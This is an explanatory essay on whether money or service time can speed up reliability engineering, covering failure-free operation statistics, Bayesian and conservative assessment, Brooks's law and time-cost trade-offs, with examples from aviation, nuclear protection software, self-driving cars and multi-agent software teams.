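# Can money speed up reliability engineering, or does it take time in service?

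## What reliability is, and what money and time can each buy

Reliability engineering is the study of how often and why systems fail, and the work of making them fail less often. Most products can fail occasionally without much harm, but a failure in an aircraft's flight controls, a nuclear reactor's shutdown system or a self-driving car can kill people, so regulators and the public want such failures to be extremely rare. Some engineers think a developer can reach the required reliability sooner by spending more and hiring better people, while others think part of the job takes years of use, whatever the budget. This disagreement now matters to companies competing to develop and release artificial intelligence (AI).

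Reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated time, in stated conditions. A car's air bag has two jobs, and engineers measure its reliability differently for each. It must inflate in a serious crash, which may never happen in the life of the car. Engineers measure this by the probability of failure on demand, the share of serious crashes in which the bag stays folded. The bag must also stay folded the rest of the time, which they measure by a failure rate, the number of unwanted inflations per hour of driving. If the bag inflates in 999 out of 1,000 serious crashes, its probability of failure on demand is one in 1,000. Cutting that to one in 10,000 adds what engineers call a nine, because the success rate rises from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

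Reliability targets can be set per demand or per hour of operation. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives targets of one failure in 1,000 demands for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, and one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft flight control.

The words "in stated conditions" matter because a system that is reliable in one setting can fail in another. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was dependable on that rocket. Engineers reused it on Ariane 5, where its assumptions about its surroundings no longer held, and the new rocket failed catastrophically (National Research Council, *Software for Dependable Systems*, 2007).

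Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has the reliability claimed for it. For an air bag, the evidence might be crash tests, analysis of the wiring and the record of earlier models. The driver doesn't see this evidence, and before a crash, an air bag that fails in one crash out of ten looks the same as one that fails in one out of a million.

### Making a system reliable and knowing that it is

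The question of whether money can buy reliability covers two tasks. One is building a system that rarely fails, and the other is confirming its low failure rate with enough confidence to risk lives on it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which sets out the field's standard vocabulary, separates the methods that give a system the ability to deliver trustworthy service from those that give people confidence in that ability.

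A system can be reliable before anyone has grounds to say so. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on digital flight electronics, although the authority's head of avionics conceded that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software. By 2000 Littlewood could write that the service records of recent civil aircraft had vindicated the safety claims their makers made before service. Those claims were true from the first day, but the evidence for them took years to accumulate.

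People can also have more confidence in a system than its reliability justifies. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) mentions that the early Space Shuttle software, which was expensive and heavily checked, had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. It also describes how a system can fall short of a very strict requirement and still pass every test that anyone can afford to run.

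Engineers more often fail to demonstrate reliability than to achieve it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back over twenty years of critical software and repeated their original judgment that requirements are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can satisfy, and even more often beyond what they can show they have satisfied. A developer may therefore build a sufficiently reliable system on schedule but be unable to show that it is reliable enough.

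### Wear-out faults and design faults

Each task is harder for some kinds of fault than for others. Wear-out faults develop as a part ages, such as when a connector corrodes, a seal hardens, or metal cracks after repeated loading. Each copy of the part ages separately, and physical processes are mostly continuous, so engineers can test a modest sample and infer a good deal about the rest. They can then replace the part before it is likely to fail.

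A design fault is a mistake in the plan, so every copy has it from the first day. The National Research Council describes a car whose air bags went off if the driver pressed the brake while the radio was on and a rear window was moving. This could happen even with every component in perfect order. Simulation tools found the fault in the electronic design, so the maker had no cars to recall.

Software has only design faults, since code doesn't corrode. If a program fails in some set of circumstances, it will fail every time exactly those circumstances recur. Littlewood argues that probability still applies, because nobody knows when those circumstances will next occur. The time of the next failure is therefore uncertain, and a failure rate can describe that uncertainty. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect reject probabilities for design faults altogether, but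 Littlewood's argument seems stronger.

The failure rate is harder to estimate. An engineer who sees software pass a test learns little about how it will handle a slightly different input, because nothing guarantees that it behaves similarly on both. Faults also differ enormously in how often they appear. Littlewood reproduces data that E. N. Adams collected from problem reports on nine large IBM products. The most frequent faults, about one percent or less of the total, each appeared about once in 19 months of running. Roughly a third of all the faults would each appear about once in 5,000 years. Testing clears out the frequent faults before the rare ones.

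New kinds of system are harder still, since they have no predecessors whose record might warn the designer. The de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, had rectangular windows, and cracks started at their corners. According to *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017), pressurization tests missed the problem because they imitated flight imperfectly. It was discovered only after two aircraft were lost in 1953 and 1954. The Comet also shows that the two categories overlap, since its design made the metal wear out early.

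### Calendar time and exposure

"Time in service" can mean either calendar time or exposure. Calendar time passes at the same speed for everyone. Exposure is the amount of realistic operation a system has been through, measured in hours, miles, flights or uses. It adds up across units, so a thousand units that run for one year give a thousand unit-years. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine will appear about ten times a year in a fleet of 50,000.

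Money can buy exposure. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organization RAND, estimated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support a claim that they match human drivers. Their study, cited in Strigini's 2021 slides, says a test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same arithmetic, a thousand cars would take about 15 months. But those cars would have to be on public roads before anyone had shown they were safe enough to be there, and other road users would carry the risk. A developer that isn't allowed to field unproven units can't buy exposure this way, however much money it has.

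Some faults appear only after a unit has run for a set time, however many units are in use. HPE, a maker of computer servers, warned customers that certain of its storage drives would fail after 32,768 hours of power, or about three years and nine months. A thousand such drives could run for a year, accumulating a thousand drive-years, without revealing the fault. The Boeing 787 had a similar fault. According to a directive from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the Federal Register (2015), a software counter in each of the aircraft's four main generator control units overflowed after 248 days of continuous power. Because all four had the same fault, units switched on together would also shut down together, and the aircraft would lose its alternating-current power, even in flight. Running more aircraft in parallel would not have exposed the fault early, but Boeing found it through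 laboratory testing. The interim remedy was to switch the power off at least every 120 days, an hour's work that the FAA priced at $85.

Exposure must also represent the conditions in which the fleet will operate. Bishop and colleagues point out that a summer of driving is a poor sample of winter, and that a single test car can't sample all the regions where a fleet will later operate. Fleet growth also affects how long the evidence lasts. Suppose assessors start out 92 percent sure that a design has no dangerous fault. After a year without a mishap, their method supports 95 percent confidence that the fleet will complete five times as much further operation without one. A fleet of constant size would take five years to do that much driving, but one that keeps growing at the same steady rate as before would take about a year and a half. Faster production therefore provides evidence sooner,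 but the developer also needs more evidence sooner.

Design changes complicate the count of miles, because miles driven by the old version are evidence about the new one only if the change did no harm. Researchers are still working out how much of the old record can be applied to the new version, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes several recent methods.

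### The rival answers

Some people think reliability comes from design, testing and talent, which money can buy. George Low took charge of the Apollo spacecraft project after a fire killed three men, and he gave a first-hand version of this view in a 1979 talk, printed in the National Academy of Engineering's *Outlook for Nuclear Power* (1980). "The proof of the system came from the test program," he said. NASA tested everything from single parts to complete systems, made what he called enormous investments in facilities that simulated space conditions, and chose its ground controllers from its best engineers.

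The weak point of this view is its assumption that good work guarantees the result. Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary for very reliable software but finds no evidence that it is sufficient. Large budgets don't guarantee reliability either. The United States ordered an air traffic control system that could be out of service for no more than three seconds a year. According to Avižienis and colleagues, the project failed at a cost of $1.5 billion, and the new contract of 1994 allowed five minutes. Low also remarked that some people doubted Apollo would have succeeded without the lessons of the fire.

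Others argue that rare faults show themselves only in service. Downer, who makes the strongest case for this view, argues that tests and models always differ from the real world in ways their designers can't fully list. When the target is one failure in a billion hours, even a slight mismatch can invalidate the calculation. By this reasoning, safety predictions for new airliners should be worthless, yet they have mostly come true. Downer explains that manufacturers have spent almost seventy years refining one basic type of airframe, changing it slowly and learning from each accident, so regulators can infer a new aircraft's reliability from its predecessors' record. Even electronic flight controls and composite materials were used in military aircraft for decades before airliners adopted them. A developer with a fundamentally different design would have to start almost from the beginning.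 Downer's later book, *Rational Accidents*, applies the same argument to other hazardous technologies.

Downer's test case is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that broke with the usual design. It made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, a record Downer considers ten times worse than that of ordinary jetliners. But a single crash is weak evidence for a rate. The argument also depends on what counts as a small change. Downer acknowledges research in which many aviation engineers described the move to composites as radical, but sets their view aside. If those engineers are right, the industry has managed at least one radical change without a crash record like Concorde's.

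A third position is that each camp is right about a different task, because design, testing and talent make a system reliable, while service eventually proves that it is. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, apply a similar idea in their rule for releasing self-driving cars. The developer first uses a feasible amount of testing, rigorous engineering and a sound safety culture to establish a reasonable expectation that the cars will be safe. It may then release them with less confidence than traditional methods require, provided it accepts stricter duties to monitor them in use and act on what it learns.

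This third position is the most plausible of the three, but its division between what money and time can buy isn't clean. Downer would object that manufacturers needed the lessons of service to make jetliners reliable, as well as to prove that they were. Money also buys some proof. Littlewood and Strigini note that how much testing is feasible depends on funds, and that cheap computing now makes very long simulated tests possible, which shifts the doubt to whether the test set-up is correct. Much of the dispute depends on how many of a system's dangerous faults capable people can find by analysis and testing, and how many will turn up only in use. The answer probably differs for each system.

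Four cases are worth comparing because they combined money, time and exposure differently. Apollo had a huge budget, a deadline and few flights. TCAS, the alarm that warns airline pilots of an impending collision, took decades to develop. Boeing built the 737 MAX by changing an aircraft with a long service record, under pressure from a competitor. Developers of self-driving cars have spent heavily and can collect miles on many vehicles at once. All four cases are famous, and they differ in much besides budget and schedule. They can show what is possible or how a project went wrong, but four chosen cases can't prove a general law.

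## How much failure-free operation a reliability claim needs

A developer who wants to prove through service that a system is reliable needs to know how long that will take. Statisticians can work this out from a short argument, and for the strictest claims it takes longer than anyone can wait.

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Systems with high failure rates seldom survive long tests, so a clean run is evidence against the high rates. To reach a confidence of c, an engineer looks for the rate at which a clean run of that length would have had only a 1 − c chance of happening. That means setting e^(−λt) equal to 1 − c, which gives:

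λ = −ln(1 − c) / t

After t hours of operation without a failure, an engineer can claim with confidence c that the true failure rate is no higher than −ln(1 − c)/t. At 95 percent confidence, this limit is about three divided by the number of failure-free hours. A thousand failure-free hours therefore support a claim of at most one failure in about 333 hours. A claim of at most one failure in a billion hours needs about three billion failure-free hours, or 4.6 billion at 99 percent confidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table with the same two figures from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics.

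An airliner might fly 3,000 hours a year. A fleet of 1,000 would take 1,000 years to collect three billion hours, and a fleet of 10,000 would take 100 years. Daniels and Tudor cite a Boeing count of about 27,000 commercial jets in service worldwide. If all of them carried the same system, it would take 37 years. If the system failed once during that time and nobody changed it, the requirement would rise from three billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

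There is a sensible reason for such a strict target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a rate of one failure in a billion hours gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a one-in-ten chance of suffering the failure in 30 years. That is a reasonable requirement for each critical system, since an aircraft has many of them. But at 3,000 hours per aircraft a year, the fleet would fly only 90 million hours in those 30 years, which is 3 percent of what the claim needs. Even a fleet's full service record therefore can't confirm that its makers met the target.

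Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. Their target was ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. At that rate, one unit would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 units, the average wait for a failure would be 114 years, and a test with acceptable error rates would need three failures, which would take 342 years. Butler and Finelli added that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that developers can rarely test more than ten, a thousandth of that number.

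The exception is a system that acts rarely, because a tester can run its cases faster than they arise in service. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the same target needs about 1.3 years of testing for a system that acts once a day, and 16 days for one that acts once a month. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it can hardly go faster than flying it.

Emergency protection systems benefit from this, and their targets are often more modest too. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, calculate that 4,602 failure-free demands support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands at 99 percent confidence. They report that the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear station was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but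 the industry's experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Testers later ran enough realistic demands to support the revised figure with high confidence, although the regulator had already licensed the reactor.

### Miles without a death

RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same formula to self-driving cars, with miles in place of hours. With the limit set at the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and the confidence at 95 percent, the formula gives 275 million miles without a death.

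The test is harder to pass than it sounds. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths in that distance on average, so they would have only a 5 percent chance of finishing with none. Even cars twice as safe would pass only about 22 percent of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the miles needed when some deaths occur:

| What the driving must show, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
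|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 percent better than human drivers' (with an 80 percent chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the cars were 20 percent safer, there would be about 99 deaths in the 11 billion miles. If they were only 5 percent safer, showing this would take 215 billion miles. The distances in the columns for injuries and crashes are much shorter, and a well-funded developer can cover them. But a low crash rate is evidence about deaths only if the two have a stable relationship, and a machine might have few crashes but severe ones.

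Kalra and Paddock assumed a test fleet of 100 cars, which would take about 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. In a December 2025 exchange on a system-safety mailing list, Derek Jones, who writes about evidence-based software engineering, called this calculation "just silly". Jones calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the same distance in 14 years.

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock had asked how a developer could argue before release that a car was safe enough for mass use. Judging a car after regulators have allowed it onto the roads in large numbers is a different, easier problem. Jones's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a fleet that a developer can usually have only after release.

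### When the assumptions fail

Every figure so far assumes that the failure rate is constant and that the test matches the conditions of service. Daniels and Tudor think software seldom behaves this way. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then failed on 29 February 2020. As with the HPE storage drives, a larger fleet wouldn't have revealed the fault sooner, although a tester who set the clock forward could have found it quickly.

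A book chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, lists further conditions for counting past service under IEC 61508. The software must be the same version throughout, future use must match past use, and whoever kept the record must have noticed every failure. The chapter argues that even a slight mismatch in use can greatly reduce confidence, because software can behave very differently on slightly different inputs.

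None of this reduces the amount of failure-free operation required, because when an assumption fails, failure-free hours usually support a weaker claim than the formula suggests. Strigini defends the calculation on similar grounds, arguing that it describes the best possible conditions and that many claims are overoptimistic even then. Daniels and Tudor agree that these models can't generally demonstrate extreme reliability. They disagree with Littlewood and Strigini mainly over whether other evidence can make up for this.

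### What earlier belief adds

The classical calculation uses only the test results, but anyone who develops a flight control system forms some idea of how good it is before testing starts. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor expresses this prior belief as a probability for each possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities as evidence arrives.

Littlewood and Strigini first considered an observer with no useful prior belief, who treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t0 hours without a failure, the observer has come to doubt the high rates. Averaging the survival chance e^(−λt) over the updated beliefs gives the chance of a further t hours without failure:

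t0 / (t + t0)

Under this formula, a system that has run without failure for some period has an even chance of running that long again. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of 9,000 more is 10 percent, and the chance of a million more is about one in 1,000. A 99 percent chance of getting through the next 1,000 hours requires 99,000 failure-free hours first.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that such complete ignorance is unrealistic. But assuming it gives exactly the same limit as the classical formula, three divided by the number of failure-free hours, so the assumption isn't why the answer is so bleak.

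A much stronger conclusion can depend almost entirely on what the observer believed before the test. Suppose the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and there is time to test it for only 1,000. To reach the required 50 percent, the observer has to start at 46 percent in one of the paper's examples and at 49.9 percent in another.

Strong prior belief may be justified, but it needs its own evidence, which might be a good record on earlier projects. If a development method has succeeded on all n of its past projects, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the estimated chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92 percent, and it takes 98 in a row to reach 99 percent. "Success" here means that the product met its extreme reliability target, which nobody has confirmed for most past projects.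 The estimate also assumes that the past projects resemble the new one. Littlewood and Strigini asked how similar an automatic landing system is to electronic flight controls, and found no convincing way to measure the similarity.

The best counterevidence is the record of airliner software. Regulators accept this software if its developers follow DO-178B or its successor, guidelines which set objectives for development but no numerical failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini thought that following such guidelines provided far less assurance than needed. Daniels and Tudor answer that in nearly 30 years, no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed this way failed to meet its requirements.

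That record justifies more prior belief than anyone could have had in 1993. It has a gap, however, because software can meet requirements that are wrong. Daniels and Tudor mention an Airbus A320 that overran a runway at Warsaw in 1993, partly because its software, as specified, held back the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear legs carried weight. The record also took decades of service to build. A company with a new kind of product can hire people who know the method, but it can't buy a record of how well the method works on that product.

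An assessor may also have grounds to think that a program contains no dangerous faults. If the chance of this is 90 percent, the chance of surviving any period, however long, is at least 90 percent, whereas t0/(t + t0) falls toward zero as t grows. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses this idea to explain how an airliner can reasonably enter service. The A320 family had made over 62 million flights, while the tests before certification might supply only 1,000. On the first day, the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, not in all 62 million flights. A clean record then supports a prediction for the next six months of a larger fleet.

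The weak point is the source of the 90 percent figure. Littlewood and Strigini complained in their 2011 review that nobody collects data on how often a property that engineers have "proved" about a program turns out to be false.

### Finding and fixing faults

Most software fails many times during testing, and its developers fix the faults as they find them. Reliability growth models use the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate the program's current mean time to failure and predict how it will improve. Littlewood and Strigini considered these predictions accurate in many cases, but only for modest reliability targets and when the tests resemble real use.

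In tests of a command and control system, reliability grew much more slowly than test time. By the 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of test time, and its modelled mean time to failure was 288.8 units. By the 130th failure, test time had grown nearly 12-fold, to 74,364 units, but the modelled mean time to failure had grown less than fourfold, to 1,054.1.

Those two rows give a rough estimate of the test time needed to add a nine. If mean time to failure grows as a fixed power of test time, the power is about 0.53, close to a square root. A tenfold gain would then take about eighty times the test time. This is very approximate because it fits a curve to two points from one program and one model. The rows from the 40th to the 90th failure give about a hundredfold, and those from the 90th to the 130th give about 55. All three figures are well above ten, and Littlewood and Strigini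 consistently found diminishing returns in other data. The cause is the spread of fault sizes in Adams's IBM data. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it helps less.

Butler and Finelli extended a growth model to the aviation target, using data from an earlier NASA experiment in which researchers recorded the failure rates of six programs as they removed bugs. For one program, the trend implied that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed. The estimates for the six programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. A trend extended so far beyond the data is not trustworthy, and its prediction of steady improvement may be optimistic.

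### Why a change weakens the old record

The failure-free formulas use a single failure rate, λ. When developers fix a fault or change the design, the system has a new rate, so the earlier hours count only to the extent that an assessor is confident the change did no harm. That confidence may well be justified for a simple fix, but it has to be extremely high to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

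Littlewood and Strigini write that most reliability growth models assume either that every fix is perfect or that good and bad fixes average out. These assumptions are unacceptable for a safety-critical system, because there is no limit to how much harm one bad fix can cause. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time afterward without a failure. There is evidence that the reliability of some large systems eventually stops improving, because a further fix is as likely to add a fault as to remove one.

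Daniels and Tudor say the count of failure-free hours should restart after any change, unless the developer can show that the old data still apply. They compare a program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing with one that failed ten times in the same number of hours and had all ten faults fixed. Neither program has any known faults, but only the first one's record gives good grounds to expect another 10,000 hours without failure.

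### Working from the worst case

Discarding the whole record seems wasteful when a change is small. Assessors also rarely know enough to give a probability for every possible failure rate, as a full Bayesian calculation requires. Conservative Bayesian inference addresses both problems. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than" one in 1,000. Many sets of prior beliefs fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favorable result.

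Bishop and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who is 99 percent sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands but, to be cautious, claims a failure rate of only one in 1,000. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there is a 1 percent chance that the system fails on every demand. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about one in 100, ten times what the expert claimed.

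Failure-free operation soon rules out a very unreliable system, and strong prior confidence can then save a lot of testing. Suppose an assessor wants 95 percent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The classical method requires about 3,000 demands without a failure. If the assessor is already 90 percent sure that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the worst-case calculation requires only about 830. If the assessor is only 50 percent sure, it requires about 3,270, more than the classical method. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible level. That may be true, but the reliability claim would then depend much more on the evidence behind that confidence.

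The same method can estimate how much new evidence an old record can replace. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a self-driving car that had operated safely in winter and was about to operate in summer. If an assessor was 90 percent sure that summer was no more dangerous than winter, then under the paper's assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace about 120 summer ones.

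With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the first 1,000 winter scenarios raised confidence in the safety claim from 84 to 90 percent. More winter driving added little, because the assessor's initial beliefs capped confidence close to 90 percent. The car also hadn't changed, which made this an easy case. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues left extending their method to software updates for future work.

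A conservative assessment can still be unsafe in some respects. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the most pessimistic beliefs for one claim may not be the most pessimistic for another. They also cite work showing that even slight correlation between failures can change the results significantly. Their 2026 paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examines a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. If the monitor's logs record failures but don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, an assessor who tries to use them cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

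The 2026 paper also shows how a single failure can affect confidence when nobody changes the software. If the engineers aimed for 99.99 percent correct decisions and the monitor failed once after a very long clean run, it would need about 9,999 further correct decisions to restore the earlier confidence. That is a serious setback, but much less severe than starting again.

### No fixed limit

Writers have often cited the 1993 paper as proof that nobody can justify a claim stricter than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini denied having set any such figure and called the idea of one limit for all systems absurd. A nuclear protection program might have a few lines of code, while air traffic control depends on huge networks of interacting software. The claim an assessor can justify depends on the system, the available evidence, the money for testing and what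 engineers already know about similar products.

They still thought some requirements definitely could not be demonstrated before service. The requirements had also become stricter. Sizewell B's protection system had needed a failure probability of one in ten million per demand, while a newer British reactor design called for one in a billion.

When simulated tests are cheap, the main doubt becomes whether the test itself is right. The simulator has to present realistic situations, and the oracle, the part that checks whether each output is correct, has to detect every dangerous failure. If the developers are 99 percent sure that it does, there is still a 1 percent chance that it doesn't, in which case a billion clean runs may hide a failure that the oracle can't detect. Buying more computers to repeat the same test doesn't reduce that doubt.

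## What extra money and staff do to a schedule

Besides collecting evidence that a system is reliable, a developer has to build it, find its faults and fix them. How much money can speed this up depends on how much of the work people can do at the same time. The simplest model is:

T = S + P/n

T is the total time. S is the serial work, the steps that must wait for one another. P is the parallel work, which the developer can divide among more people or machines, and n is the amount of staff and equipment as a multiple of what the project started with. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law.

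Suppose a project has four years of serial work and six years of parallel work, so it takes ten years with its original resources. Doubling the resources cuts this to seven years, and multiplying them by ten cuts it to 4.6 years (4 + 6/10). Going from ten times the original resources to a hundred times saves only about another half a year, and the project will still take at least four years however much is spent.

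Reliability engineering involves a lot of both parallel and serial work. Engineers can use a hundred test rigs at once to look for faults, but they can't test a repair until they have found the cause and designed the fix. If the repair exposes another fault, they have to repeat those steps. AI safety research is also a mix of parallel and serial work.

Extra staff save less time than the model predicts, because people sharing the parallel work get in each other's way. The model also treats S as fixed, but money can sometimes reduce it. A developer unsure which of three designs will work can pay to build all three at once instead of trying them in turn, or can start production before testing ends, at the risk of having to redo the production work.

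### Adding people to a late project

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," a claim now known as Brooks's law. Newcomers need training, which takes up the time of the people who already know the system. A larger team also has more to coordinate. If everyone may need to talk to everyone else, n people have n(n − 1)/2 channels of communication, so four people have six and eight have 28.

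In a hypothetical project, four programmers have three months of work left, or 12 person-months, and their manager hires four more. Each newcomer needs a month of training from one of the original four, so nothing gets built in the first month. If all eight then worked at the original pace, they would finish in another month and a half, two weeks ahead of the old schedule. If coordination reduced each person's output by a quarter, they would need two months and finish no earlier than the original four would have alone. With the same reduction, hiring would delay a project with two months of work left by about ten days and shorten one with six months left by a month.

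Losing about a quarter of each person's output when a team doubles is realistic, at least for volunteer projects. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, studied 201 open source projects on GitHub, with teams of two to 1,711 people. Doubling a team was associated with a 22 to 30 percent fall in the average member's output, after allowing for how many colleagues' code each member edited and how often. A doubled team's total output would therefore be 40 to 56 percent higher. If the same pattern held for a tenfold increase in staff, output would rise only three to four times, and the ten-year project above would take between 5.4 and 6 years instead of 4.6.

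Other researchers have found the opposite. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues that open source output grows faster than team size. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study by Murić and colleagues that reached the same conclusion for GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors. Gote and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers choose projects and measure output. Most GitHub projects are tiny, so a random sample contains hardly any large teams. Their own sample covers the whole range of team sizes, which makes it more convincing, though team size alone explained less than 15 percent of the variation in output per person.

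Findings from this kind of data can also depend on the tool used to extract it. *Oops!...I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated three influential studies of software projects with four extraction tools, and the choice of tool alone changed the conclusion of one. All the GitHub studies compare teams of different sizes, whereas Brooks was writing about people who join a project when it is already late. The studies support the part of the argument about coordination but provide little evidence about training.

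AI agents need much less training than new employees, but they still have to coordinate. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) recorded 1,902 runs in which teams of up to 16 AI agents wrote software. The number of messages at first grew almost with the square of the team size, as Brooks's formula predicts, mainly because the agents introduced themselves to each other. In the largest teams, the growth leveled off as agents began broadcasting to everyone. When eight agents shared a task with only four parts, the four with nothing to do sent 62 percent of the messages.

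In one experiment, they split an eight-step calculation among eight agents, one step each, and all ten runs failed for the same reason. The agents never settled whether to round at every step or once at the end. They discussed it in every run, but the decision fell between two agents' steps and neither was responsible for it. Dividing work more finely creates more boundaries between parts, and a fault at a boundary can survive even if every part is correct on its own.

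Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents from one to 32. Average text use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight, but total use kept rising with team size. These figures measure computing use, so they don't show which team would finish first.

### What it costs to go faster

Economists have studied the trade-off between time and cost in industry since the 1960s. They usually express it as an elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises when a firm cuts the schedule by one percent. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) estimated this trade-off for 29 product innovations and analyzed why it was steeper for some. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* did the same for 20 projects in which firms set up factories abroad using American technology. Speed cost more in large projects and in those whose technology nobody had yet used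 commercially. This suggests that a developer would also pay more to speed up the work of making a new kind of system reliable.

Speeding up development costs less when a firm builds on existing technology. *The Speed and Cost of Industrial Innovation* compared about 200 Japanese and American firms. It found that the Japanese firms had large advantages in time and cost when they built on technology from outside the firm, but no apparent advantage when they developed the technology themselves. A firm that adopts outside technology skips serial work that others have already done.

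Dierickx and Cool (1989) named the general problem "time compression diseconomies" in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*. They claim that spending a given amount on research over two years produces more know-how than spending it all in one. They compare this to students, who may learn less in a one-year business degree than in a two-year degree even if the school doubles everything except the time. In their best-known illustration, a British lord tells an American visitor that a lawn as fine as his takes five centuries of upkeep as well as good soil, seed, watering and mowing, all of which the visitor can easily buy.

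Dierickx and Cool also note that improvements often begin with requests from customers, so a firm that doesn't yet have many customers may find it harder to build technical knowledge. But they say a rival can sometimes find a substitute for an asset that took years to accumulate. Xerox had spent years building an extensive network for servicing its copiers, and part of that network lost its value when Canon designed copiers that needed less service.

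The largest of these studies, Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida's *Time compression (dis)economies* (2018), analyzed 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010. It estimated that about 88 percent of them would have cost less if they had gone faster. On average, finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million. Only 12 percent were already moving so fast that going faster would have raised their cost. So a slow project may be able to go faster, and some delays are waste. However, oil and gas is an old industry, and these firms mostly knew what they were building.

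Almost all of this research measures cost and delivery dates. The data end when the plant opens or the product goes on sale, so they don't include later failures. A firm can also meet a deadline by testing less, and the data will then show a fast, cheap project even though customers receive a less reliable product.

Estimates of what reliability itself costs are scarcer and weaker. *The Cost of Quality* (Ganssle, 2012) describes a calculation by O. Benediktsson that software whose failure could kill one person takes about 1.7 times the effort of ordinary software. According to the same calculation, a company with very mature development processes could produce it for no more than an ordinary company spends on ordinary software. This gives some support to the view that talent and good management can buy reliability. But Benediktsson got the effort figures from a standard cost-estimating model,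 and they depend on the assumption that following the recommended practices delivers the intended level of safety.

Success rates at British fertility clinics provide a rare measure of quality. Srikanth, Anand and Stan (2021), in *The origins of time compression diseconomies*, found that clinics that built up experience faster had lower success rates, and that the effect was worse in clinics that mainly treated complex cases. Staff may need time between cases to work out what went wrong. But fertility treatment fails often enough for researchers to compare clinics, and it isn't clear that the result carries over to systems that almost never fail.

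### Building before testing ends

Governments often try to save time by starting production while tests are still running. In the model's terms, this turns serial work into parallel work. It succeeds if the tests reveal few problems, but if they reveal many, the maker has to rebuild the units it has already made.

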